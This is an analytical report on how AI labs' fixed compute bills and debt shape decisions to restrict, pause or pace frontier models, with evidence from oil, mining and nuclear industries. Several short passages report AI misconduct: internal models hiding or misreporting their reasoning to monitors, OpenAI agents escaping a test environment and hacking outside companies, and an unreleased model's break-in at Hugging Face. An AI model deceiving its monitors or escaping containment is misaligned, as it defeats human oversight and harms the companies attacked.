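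The June ban fell almost entirely within Anthropic's second quarter. Revenue averaged about $127 million a day in that quarter and $185 million in the next. At those rates, Anthropic took in between $2.3 billion and $3.3 billion during the 18 days of the ban. If Fable 5 would have raised that by 20 percent, as the 90-day example assumes for a new model, the ban cost Anthropic between $0.5 billion and $0.7 billion, or at most 4 percent of third-quarter revenue. The true loss was probably smaller, because customers had hardly begun to use Fable 5 and many could switch to Opus 4.8.

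OpenAI's revenue was about $2 billion a month in the spring, so on the same assumption, the 13-day delay to GPT-5.6 cost it less than $0.2 billion.

Anthropic's revenue growth did slow afterward, from about 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Mowshowitz blames unpopular Opus models, a strong new OpenAI model and the rule that Anthropic must keep Fable users' data for 30 days, which some businesses cannot accept. Others blamed the summer season. Anthropic needs the data to spot people misusing the model, and admitted in June that the rule carried "real costs" with customers. The rule applied throughout the third quarter, so it may well have cost Anthropic more than the ban did.

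Lost trust could also have played a part. In early July, Fortune (2026) argued that customers had learned from even temporary controls not to depend on American frontier models for anything essential. But Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic struggled in comparison with OpenAI and others, and a general distrust of American models cannot explain that difference, because the government had also restricted OpenAI's launch. Of the two companies, though, only Anthropic lost a model its customers were already using.

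Ball's point about a worldwide market is harder to test, because the restrictions ended before they could change anyone's building plans. Anthropic added about $245 billion of obligations after the end of June, so the company and its suppliers evidently expected to keep selling abroad. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) found that the ban hardly changed its central forecast, a share sale in late 2026 at a valuation of about $1.1 trillion, but raised the chance of a much worse outcome until the government lifted the order. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, about four weeks earlier than that forecast.

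Anthropic owes suppliers about $5.9 billion a month in the year from October 2026. If a permanent restriction let only 100 companies buy its models, each would have to spend about $59 million a month just to cover that bill. The June controls were much narrower, since they left older models on sale worldwide, but income from those models would shrink as rivals improved.

Anthropic told investors that the government could impose similar controls again. But its warning of "material revenue losses" was about February, when the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its models and the Defense Department called the company a supply-chain risk, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

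### Compute, security and publicity

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview despite its fixed compute bills, but this counts against the critics' argument only if Anthropic had enough chips to sell the model widely. If it did not, it may have presented a chip shortage as caution.

Anthropic did not release a model of this class to everyone until June, a month after it leased Colossus 1. It planned to include the model, Fable 5, in its subscription plans for only two weeks, after which subscribers would pay for each use until there was enough capacity.

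Competition changed that plan. From July 20, Anthropic permanently included Fable 5 in its more expensive subscriptions, for up to half of a user's limit. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, thinks GPT-5.6 Sol left Anthropic little choice, since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without the company's best model. He wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to free up chips for serving it. If so, holding the model back would have left more chips for training the next one.

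Security can explain why Anthropic still limited Mythos to vetted organizations in November while anyone could buy Fable, but scarce compute cannot. The two are the same underlying model and had the same price in June, so an hour of chip time earned about as much from either. They differ in their safeguards, so Anthropic must have limited Mythos because of what people could do with it. The choice of early users for Mythos Preview also suggests this. They included maintainers of open-source software, who are unlikely to be the highest bidders, and a company that was only short of chips would have sold access to the highest bidders.

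In the month before the June launch, Anthropic also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, knowing that this would annoy customers.

Anthropic was short of chips and did not yet have the safeguards, and both probably contributed to its decision to restrict Mythos Preview. The decision is therefore only moderately good evidence that a company with large commitments will give up revenue for safety. Anthropic certainly gave up revenue by continuing to limit Mythos, but not much, because it could sell Fable to everyone else.

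The other two restrictions are weak evidence of what the companies would choose. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and OpenAI accepted the White House's request while saying publicly that it would have preferred another way. Both cases show that a government can stop the sale of a model within hours, however much the developer owes for its data centers.

A more cynical explanation is that restrictions are good advertising. Werd I/O's *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* calls the government's intervention a coup for the industry, because a technology that officials consider too powerful to release sounds like a valuable product. This could be part of why Anthropic published a long account of Mythos Preview before selling it. The advertising motive fits the June episodes poorly, because Anthropic had already launched Fable 5 and had to apologize to its customers,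 and both companies asked for a different process.

### Stronger models inside the companies

In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described debates inside the two companies, drawing on more than two dozen sources who knew about them. The sources said that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released, and that these models are difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. They said some models had hidden their reasoning or given false accounts of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Employees disagreed about whether to restrict future models to internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones entirely.

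Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, which is the pressure the critics describe. Their fear was about future decisions, and the article gives no case in which executives released a model against the advice of safety staff.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security. Among these episodes, this is the only known case of a company delaying a training run for such a reason. Anthropic did not name the model or say how long the delay lasted. The delay may have cost the company little during a chip shortage.

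A developer can benefit from a model without selling it. According to Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company's models write "a large and growing share" of its code and do more and more of its research. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Keeping such a model internal therefore does not leave the clusters idle. A few thousand employees need far fewer chips than the hundreds of millions of people who, according to Anthropic, had access to Fable 5, but the company can use the remaining chips to run older models for customers or train the next one.

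Mowshowitz argued that the restrictions on GPT-5.6 slowed its release but not the work on its successor, so the gap between public and internal models would grow. Later events are consistent with his argument. OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-6 Astra by the autumn, and Anthropic had released two more versions of Mythos by November.

Unlike a rule that covers only sales, the June order also stopped Anthropic's foreign employees from using the new models. That could have slowed research, at least until the government relaxed the order two weeks later.

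For the same reason, holding back a release may do little for safety. Unreleased models caused some of the most serious incidents of 2026, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The prospectus warns that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, could damage the training of later models if the company relies on that model for research. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

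A model that only employees use keeps the chips busy but brings in no revenue from customers. Anthropic's bills rise from October 2027, and it would have to cover them with revenue from older models while rivals were free to release newer ones. Some people suggest that, as a compromise, companies keep their strongest models to themselves and sell products that use them. Anthropic already does this with Claude Security, which runs on the restricted Mythos 5.2.

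## Oil wells, mines and nuclear plants: measured effects of debt and sunk capital

The restrictions of 2026 covered a handful of models at two companies, during a chip shortage and with rivals close behind. These cases are too few to show how much fixed costs mattered. Economists have better evidence from older industries, where dozens or hundreds of firms own similar wells, mines or plants but differ in how they raised the money or how customers pay them.

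Their studies also help to separate the effect of owning sunk equipment from the effect of owing fixed payments.

### Oil firms that did not wait

A firm develops a shale oil well in two steps. It drills the hole and lines it with steel for about $3.5 million, then pays a contractor a similar amount to fracture the rock and release the oil. Leaving the well idle between the two steps can cost as little as $10 a month in fees. After fracturing, stopping is too expensive, and output is highest in the first month, so the well's profit depends heavily on the price of oil when production starts.

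In late 2014 the oil price collapsed, but traders expected it to recover. By February 2015 they were paying 11 percent more for oil delivered in six months than for oil delivered immediately. A firm that had drilled a well could sell its oil in advance at the higher price and leave it underground until delivery. In *Drilling and Debt*, Gilje, Loutskina and Murphy (2017) asked whether heavily indebted firms did this as readily as others. They studied 3,557 wells and 69 listed firms, comparing wells drilled in the autumn of 2014 with wells drilled a year earlier, when firms gained nothing by waiting.

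Most firms took about a month longer to complete their wells than they had the year before, but the most indebted fifth did not delay. As a result, they lost about 5 percent of each well's value, or $124,000, and about 1.2 percent of their share value.

Every firm in this comparison had already sunk the cost of drilling, yet the firms with less debt still waited to finish their wells, so the sunk cost alone was not enough to make a firm hurry. But each firm could still save half the cost of a well by leaving it unfinished, whereas the owner of an idle AI cluster saves only the electricity.

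Firms hurried most to complete wells just before talks with lenders. Of the 69 firms, 45 had bank credit lines whose limits depended on the value of their oil reserves. Under their contracts, they renegotiated those limits on a fixed schedule, about every six months. In the month before the talks, the most indebted firms completed 22 percent of the wells they had drilled the previous autumn, compared with 9 percent in the month after. For the other firms, the share fell from 12 percent to 7 percent.

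Hurrying to complete wells before the talks increased the firms' collateral, the assets a lender can claim if the borrower defaults. Banks value a producing well more highly than an unfinished one, and they can use the first well on a lease to judge the untouched oil around it. The wells that indebted firms completed before the talks produced 417 barrels a day, compared with 292 for those they completed afterward. Gilje and colleagues estimate that hurrying by a month raised a firm's collateral by 6.9 to 13.8 percent, so it may have been reasonable for shareholders who needed the credit. A shortage of cash does not explain the hurry. Completing a well costs ten times what it can earn in its best month, so hurrying drained the firms' cash, and the most indebted firms had used only 37 percent of their credit lines on average.

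The banks could in principle have let these firms wait and shared the gain. But banks do not always know how good a borrower's reserves are or how the borrower will behave, and a completed well reduces that risk, according to *Drilling and Debt*, an account from Darden, the business school where two of the researchers teach.

The study's main weakness, which Gilje and colleagues acknowledge, is that debt was not randomly assigned and the indebted firms were smaller. They compared wells within the same six-mile square to rule out differences in the rock. They also point out that differences in management style would not explain a burst of activity just before loan talks.

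Rigsby (2020) found that firms with credit lines that depend on their reserves got about 9 percent more oil from each well than other firms, mostly in the first two years. This fits the idea that these firms choose their most productive wells to protect their credit.

Deadlines can also make firms hurry, even without debt. In *Drilling Deadlines and Oil and Gas Development*, Herrnstadt, Kellogg and Lewis found that firms with leases in Louisiana bunched their drilling just before the date when they would lose an undrilled lease. This wasn't always wasteful, because the royalties firms pay to landowners encourage firms to drill too late, and a deadline can offset that.

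Other research on the same industry suggests that debt is less of a spur. Gilje reports in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2016) that firms chose less risky investments when their debts were high and when they came close to distress. Wittry found in *(Debt) Overhang* (2019) that ordinary debt distorted resource companies' investments very little, while unsecured obligations to clean up old sites distorted them more, leading firms to postpone or drop profitable projects.

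These findings are compatible if lenders reward safe output they can see now and dislike gambles. If so, a lab under pressure from lenders would be eager to sell a finished model but less eager to start an expensive training run with an uncertain result.

### Gold mines and money already spent

In the best study of when owners shut expensive assets, *When are real options exercised?*, Moel and Tufano (1999) tested the theory of waiting behind Microsoft's caution about data centers on decisions to close mines. Closing and reopening a mine both cost money, so the theory predicts that owners will keep an open mine running at prices too low to justify reopening a closed one, and will keep a closed mine shut at prices too high to justify closing an open one. They used records from 1988 to 1997 for 285 North American gold mines, and searched news stories and company reports for the reasons behind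 each closure. Their analysis did not include debt.

The mines behaved much as the theory predicts. As the gold price fell from about $470 an ounce to $330 between 1988 and 1993, the share of mines closed for economic reasons rose from 4 percent to 16. When the price recovered, few of them reopened. The chance that a mine would be open in a given year depended above all on whether it had been open the year before:

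| | Open the year before | Closed the year before |
|---|---|---|
| Average mine | 91.5 percent | 16.0 percent |
| Gold price $10 higher | 92.8 percent | 18.3 percent |
| Running costs well above average | 84.1 percent | 8.5 percent |

("Well above average" means one standard deviation, a common measure of spread.)

Moel and Tufano also partly tested whether past spending influences the decision. They had construction costs for about half the mines and used them as a stand-in for the cost of closing. If owners kept mines open because they had spent so much on them, as Arkes and Blumer's students kept funding an unfinished plane, the mines that cost the most to build should have stayed open longest. The estimate leaned slightly that way but was too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. With about half the data missing, the test could have missed a modest effect, but probably not a strong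 one.

Running costs had a much clearer effect. Moel and Tufano estimated that the average mine spent about $200 to produce another ounce of gold, while the price averaged $367. A fall in the price could therefore make closing cheaper than continuing, particularly for a high-cost mine. A cluster costs so little to run that its owner has less reason to close it than a gold company has to close a mine, even if both correctly ignore sunk costs.

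A mine was also more likely to stay open if its owner's other mines were cheap to run. In one comparison, a mine that had been open the year before had a 65 percent chance of remaining open if its owner had several mines, and a 37 percent chance if it was the owner's only one. Mines in the same state or province did not influence one another more than distant ones did, so shared equipment is probably not the reason. Moel and Tufano suspect the reason is how companies divide money among their projects, but they could not confirm this.

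Meta may be a similar case, since its advertising profits let it go on paying for a research program that had produced disappointing models.

### Debt, cash and injuries

The oil and gold studies measure when companies produce and provide little evidence about how carefully they do it. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) asked whether companies short of money let their workplaces become more dangerous. Safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard for managers to measure.

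Researchers matched the US government's injury survey to the accounts of 2,251 listed companies from 2002 to 2009. The survey covers individual workplaces, so they could follow the same site as its parent company's finances changed. When a company's debt rose by about 22 percent of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries rose by 5.6 percent the following year, or about two more than the usual 41 in a workforce of 1,000. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5 percent.

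The comparison controls for the share of a company's assets in buildings and equipment, so owning heavy assets does not explain the result. But the link was stronger, at 7.7 percent, in industries that depend most on physical equipment, so debt and assets may reinforce each other.

Cohn and Wardlaw warn against treating the debt result as strong evidence of cause and effect. They therefore looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

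- **A tax holiday.** In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35. Injuries fell at companies with foreign profits.
- **The financial crisis.** Companies whose debts happened to fall due when credit dried up had more injuries in 2008.
- **The oil price.** When oil became more expensive, injuries fell at oil companies' other businesses, such as chemical plants.

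For the same change in cash flow, the three events imply changes in injuries of between 8.4 and 11.9 percent. Each comparison has flaws. The companies that the credit crisis hit hardest were already following a different trend before it, and the oil comparison covers only 150 workplaces. Still, if cash flow were not the cause, something else would have to produce the same pattern three times. Cohn and Wardlaw also estimate, very roughly, that each extra injury costs a company about $99,000. If so, these companies were paying for much of the harm and still let injuries rise.

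*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplaces become less safe after a company breaks a condition of its loan, because its creditors gain more control and press it to cut costs.

A shortage of money is only one way that finances can affect safety. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) examines American metal mines as world prices rose and fell. When the price of a mine's own metal rose, injuries and violations of safety rules increased substantially, because each hour spent on safety meant giving up more valuable output. When a mine received extra cash without any change in the value of its output, injuries fell. A boom brings both extra cash and more pressure to produce, and the pressure to produce generally had the stronger effect.

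### Reactors that earn only when they run

A nuclear reactor, like a compute cluster, costs a great deal to build and comparatively little to run. For decades, utilities owned the American reactors and charged prices that regulators approved. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to companies that sold the power at market prices.

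Davis and Wolfram's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (2012; NBER version 2011) uses data on each reactor's operation over 40 years to measure how performance changed after deregulation and consolidation. Operating performance rose by about 10 percent, mainly because the reactors spent less time shut down. Davis and Wolfram value the extra electricity at about $2.5 billion a year, or very roughly $50 million for each reactor that changed hands.

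The reactors' construction costs were sunk both before and after the sales, but the sales increased how much the owner lost from an idle hour. A regulated utility could recover most of its costs however well the plant ran, while the new owners earned nothing for power they did not produce. This supports the critics' claim that owners of such equipment try hard to keep it busy, though the reason here is lost revenue rather than past spending. Market prices may not explain the whole gain, because the sales also concentrated the industry. Three companies came to own about a third of its capacity, and a company that runs many reactors may be better at running them.

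Safety improved at nuclear reactors after utilities sold them, even though the plants were producing more. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in several safety measures at these reactors with changes at those the utilities kept. The critics' argument would imply that safety should suffer after a sale, and some policymakers said so at the time.

Hausman (2014), in *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, an article for general readers, concludes more cautiously that safety did not get worse and may have improved. Hausman explains that managers who sell at market prices have good reason to avoid incidents, which can shut the plant and stop its income, so some repairs would pay for themselves. Hausman also notes that the plants are aging and that some may struggle to make money in the longer run. Because serious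 reactor accidents are rare, a study like this has to rely on smaller events, which may be a poor guide to the worst ones.

### From wells and reactors to AI labs

The industries differ from AI, and from one another, in what an owner gives up by waiting:

| | Shale oil well | Gold mine | Nuclear reactor | AI cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost the owner can still avoid | About half, until the well is complete | More than half the gold price | Small | About 6 percent of the monthly cost |
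| What waiting does to the product | The oil stays underground | The gold stays underground | The power is lost | The computing is lost and the model ages |
| Customers lost to rivals | Few or none | Few or none | Few | Many, if rivals keep going |

Of these cases, running a nuclear reactor is the most similar to serving models. An owner with paying customers will probably try to shorten every interruption, as the reactors' new owners did, whether or not it has debt.

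The oil study is more relevant to companies that need outside money. Google's further funding for Anthropic depends partly on recent revenue, much as an oil firm's credit depends on its wells at the next review. Releasing a model also gives investors evidence they can check, such as sales, whereas outsiders have to take an unreleased model largely on trust. The oil firms hurried to complete wells long before they ran short of cash, so a lab with two years of reserves could face the same pressure. But the lenders behind Anthropic's chip lease rely on the racks, the rent and Broadcom's backstop, and gain little directly from an early release. Researchers could test for this pressure by checking whether labs release models just before revenue targets or funding rounds, as the oil firms completed wells before loan talks.

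The size of the effect is harder to apply to AI labs. The oil firms that waited in 2015 expected a higher price for their oil, whereas a lab that waits expects a lower price for its model, so the patience of oil firms with little debt is weak evidence that a lab with little debt would wait. Rivalry weakens the comparison further. A gold mine that closes does not lose its customers, because gold is the same whoever digs it up, and Moel and Tufano set aside the possibility that mines close or stay open to influence competitors. None of these studies measures how much a company hurries because it fears being overtaken.

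The injury studies may apply better to AI labs, because safety research also pays off slowly and is hard to value. By Cohn and Wardlaw's reasoning, OpenAI, which needs outside money, has more reason to cut such work than Anthropic, which holds large reserves. The evidence from metal mines suggests that cash only partly protects a lab from this pressure, because during a chip shortage, as when metal prices are high, safety work means giving up more sales.

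Hausman's result is the most encouraging for labs but the hardest to apply to them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a reactor to shut, and it has inspectors at every plant. Engineers also know much about which failures lead to accidents, so they can count warning signs before anyone is hurt. AI companies have no equivalent regulator, and Anthropic disputed the importance of the flaw that took Fable 5 off the market in June. Labs also know much less about which test results precede real harm.

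This difference changes how fixed costs affect the owner's behavior. A reactor's owner avoids incidents because an incident stops the income while the bills continue. A one-gigawatt reactor that sells power at $60 per megawatt-hour loses about $1.4 million for each day it is shut. The AI company in the worked example earned about $60 million a day from its one-gigawatt cluster. If a serious incident reliably took a lab's models offline, the lab's fixed bills would give it a very strong reason to be careful. But those bills give it a reason to keep training and deploying when the harm falls on people outside the company and the models stay on sale.

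## The proposal to wait 60 to 90 days between models

An AI lab that stops alone may permanently lose its customers to rivals. In the second half of 2026, people inside the leading labs began asking for ways to slow all the labs at once. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a major new model.

### From the open letter to Amodei's plan

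The main worry behind the proposal is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with less and less human help. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In June 2026 the company suggested that the leading labs, including itself, prepare to slow down together in case AI starts to develop its own replacements, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*.

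On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. So OpenAI stopped training despite hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments, in a case where the danger was immediate and OpenAI had caused it.

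A week later, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They did not ask for a pause, but asked the US government to support international work on the methods and rules that would make it possible to deliberately slow automated AI development. They argued that governments and industry may need the option to buy time, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, counted over 1,200 names the next day, and Willison gives 1,324 by August 2. OpenAI also backed the letter as a company. Its statement, reprinted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, places the need to slow down "at some point in the future".

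In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each lab gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic promised to take only the first step alone. Amodei called some kinds of coordination "legally challenging", probably because competition law restricts agreements in which rivals limit what they produce.

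*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. Amodei would also let the government block risky training. He still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

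### What would stop during the wait

The 60 to 90 days are the speed limit. During that time, a company could not use its new model to make future models more capable. The wait is much narrower than the pauses in the worked example:

| Activity | During the wait |
|---|---|
| Research on more capable AI, using the new model | Stops |
| The same research, using older models | Continues |
| Safety research, using the new model | Continues, if the law follows Anthropic's own rule |
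| Training the next model | Continues |
| Selling the new model and serving customers | Continues |

The proposal would therefore not stop training, release or serving, the three activities that keep a cluster busy. A lab could run every chip it rents throughout the wait, so the $7.5 billion cost of stopping everything for 90 days does not apply. The lab would lose only the extra help that the new model could have given its researchers.

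Help from AI in developing new models may be valuable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a METR finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. But developers would keep much of that gain while waiting 60 to 90 days between models, because older models can help too.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much waiting would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. They found that a 60-day wait after each new model would delay it by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Each day added to the wait therefore delays superintelligence by two to three days. At the lower rate, a one-year delay would require a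 wait of almost six months after every model. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The estimate depends on one model of how AI speeds up research, but a small effect is plausible in any case, because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one.

Enforcement would be difficult. A wait that begins when training ends does not stop a company from using a partly trained version of the model before then. If the rule covers only models that advance the frontier, someone has to decide which ones do, and a lab could split one big improvement into several small ones. Evaluators inside the company could catch some of these evasions. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a separate document, recommends similar steps for the whole industry.

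### What Anthropic did alone

Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment and may lengthen it. It also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if its safety and security work was not good enough by then. Anthropic also pushed back the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

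The delay to pretraining probably cost more than the 14 days did. If it left idle a quarter of the computing power that Anthropic was paying for in the third quarter, six weeks of delay would have wasted about $1.1 billion, less than 1 percent of Anthropic's cash after the share sale. Anthropic may have wasted much less, because it could have used the chips to serve customers. In November, usage limits had recently slowed or blocked work at 62 percent of companies using Claude, according to a survey cited by the analyst Nick Patience (2026).

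These steps went further than Mowshowitz had expected from the October prospectus, which he had read to mean that Anthropic would do nothing on its own beyond accepting embedded evaluators. Even a short wait restricts the use of AI to improve AI, which on his reading the company needs to keep up with its rivals.

Anthropic had already moved away from acting alone when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic turned some of its promises into recommendations for the whole industry but kept others regardless of what competitors do, including some protections against chemical and biological weapons. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that the revision removed the company's commitment to pause. Kaplan told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic raised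 $30 billion that month, so the timing is also consistent with investors having influenced the decision.

Anthropic's shareholders have limited power to stop a wait. According to the cover of its prospectus, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Shareholders can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. Amodei has said that frontier companies will need access to capital and that the public market suits this well, according to R&D World.

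### Support and opposition

Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably to the September essay, and other developers backed it. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) describes a more mixed reaction from policymakers. Pachocki had already written that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026). He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

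David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies were trying to shape the rules in their own favor, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that Anthropic had suggested a slowdown in June, only days after filing confidentially to go public, and that critics had long accused it of "doom marketing". An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's safety message as a way of strengthening its market position.

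In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a more careful version of the charge. He agrees that commercial racing is dangerous and that regulation can change it, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. He does not want the industry to police itself.

The plan only partly fits the charge of capture. The wait applies to models that advance the frontier, so it would slow the leaders most and give followers a chance to catch up. Amodei also opposes letting a federal law override stronger state laws or weaken companies' liability for harm, both of which a company seeking favorable rules would want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points, though he considers Anthropic's own safety standards badly inadequate. Audits and embedded evaluators fit the charge better, because a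 small company would find them harder to afford than Anthropic would.

Others think the plan does far too little. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. Häggström wants the car to stop. Over six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days. Gould and Bostock estimate a delay of less than half that, because research continues during the waits.

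### How investors reacted

Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent, at $98.85, in early trading on the day Amodei published the November essay. The rise is weak evidence that investors don't expect a slowdown to be very expensive, and even weaker evidence about a wait of 90 days. Investors may have decided, as Häggström did, that 14 days would change little. The stock was also less than two weeks old and moving sharply. It had fallen below its $83 offer price the week before and recovered to about $91.50 by the previous close.

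*Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that the main index of chipmakers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. The fall came after Amodei's September call, but investors had other reasons to sell. They worried about how companies would pay for data centers and whether the spending would earn a return, the same concerns that hurt CoreWeave and Oracle. A slowdown threatens chipmakers more than labs, because a lab that trains less can sell more to its customers, while a chipmaker receives fewer orders.

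### Who pays if a government orders a wait

Most of Anthropic's exit rights depend on a supplier failing to meet its obligations. For example, it may end a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda because Lambda missed a lease deadline, according to Patience. A government order to Anthropic would not put any supplier in breach.

Force majeure clauses, like the one Oracle invoked in New Mexico, often cover government orders, but they usually excuse a company from delivering something, not from paying for it. American courts can also release a buyer when an unforeseen event destroys the whole purpose of a contract. A lab would struggle to argue that Amodei's proposed wait did this, because its chips could still do nearly everything they did before. Anthropic has also told investors that government controls might return, so it could hardly call them unforeseen.

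It matters whether the government addresses its order to the lab or to the data center:

| What the government orders | Who loses money first | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The lab must not use its new model for research on more capable AI | The lab | Its research slows and its bills stay the same |
| The lab must stop a large training run | The lab | It still owes rent, though it can serve customers with the chips |
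| The data center must shut down | Probably the cloud company | It cannot provide the capacity, but it still owes interest and rent on the building |

In the last case the lab might owe nothing, since a take-or-pay customer generally pays only for capacity that is available. The cloud company's lenders would lose money only if the shutdown lasted long enough to cause a default. Google or Amazon could easily survive 90 days, but CoreWeave, with its thin cash reserves, might not. The chipmaker has already received its money. Nvidia has become more careful about supporting smaller cloud companies, and said in November that its commitments would apply only once a company had its own financing and capacity in operation.

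Anthropic's conditional and terminable commitments would give it little financial relief during an early wait. According to Cape Fear Advisors, only $4.3 billion of them falls due by the end of September 2027, about 6 percent of everything Anthropic expects to pay by then.

### Resistance or relief

The labs' leaders asked for a shared slowdown but avoided long waits alone, which suggests that fear of rivals is a stronger motive than infrastructure bills. The bills would be the same in either case, so if they were the main reason that labs refuse to slow down, a shared slowdown would be nearly as unwelcome as a solo one. Axios compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by racing while the others wait, even though all would be better off waiting together. Fixed bills increase the temptation to race, because racing on chips already paid for costs little extra.

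This evidence is weak because a company can support a rule that does not exist yet without changing anything it does. When Anthropic chose its own number of days, it chose 14 instead of 60. The Reuters report treats the gap as a sign of investor pressure, but fear of rivals would explain it just as well.

Some people suspect instead that labs want a slowdown because they can't afford the race. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, writes that a coordinated slowdown could ease financial pressure on labs, but that public evidence does not show that costs motivated the calls for one.

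How much relief labs would get depends on their contracts. Suppose a new model costs $2.4 billion to train, and having a competitive model brings in an extra $500 million a month. A lab that has to replace its model every four months spends $7.2 billion a year on training to earn $6 billion. If all labs slow to a new model every six months, each spends $4.8 billion a year to earn the same $6 billion, turning a $1.2 billion loss into a $1.2 billion profit.

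But the lab saves that $2.4 billion only if it can buy less compute. A lab on take-or-pay contracts still owes the full $7.2 billion. To break even, it would have to earn $1.2 billion from the chips it no longer needs for training, half of what they cost. Anthropic orders compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so it could begin to cut its bills only after that. The example also assumes that customers would pay as much for models that improve more slowly. Anthropic has more reason to doubt this than a lab with smaller commitments, because its commitments make sense only if its revenue keeps growing.

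The suspicion is more convincing for a lab that must raise money for capacity it has not yet ordered. OpenAI, which expects to spend $278 billion more than it brings in by 2030, fits that description better than Anthropic.

### Does waiting build up a hardware overhang?

A hardware overhang is computing power that builds up during a pause and could allow a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. Take-or-pay contracts make an overhang more likely, because suppliers keep delivering chips and the lab keeps paying for them even if it pauses training.

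OpenAI's computing power roughly tripled each year in 2024 and 2025. If a lab stopped training but its compute kept growing at that rate, it would restart with much more of it:

| Length of the pause | Extra compute at the restart |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 4 percent |
| 60 days | 20 percent |
| 90 days | 32 percent |
| One year | About 200 percent |

These figures cover only electric power. Newer chips do more work with the same power, so the increases in computing capacity would be larger, though growth may slow as the sites get bigger.

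People who worry about overhang argue that small steps are safer because researchers learn from each model before they build a stronger one, and that a pause could make them skip a step. Suppose a lab normally trains a new flagship every six months, with about 1.75 times as much compute each time. With a 90-day pause, the next model would come nine months after the last and use about 2.3 times as much compute. That step is noticeably larger, but similar to jumps that labs already make by choice.

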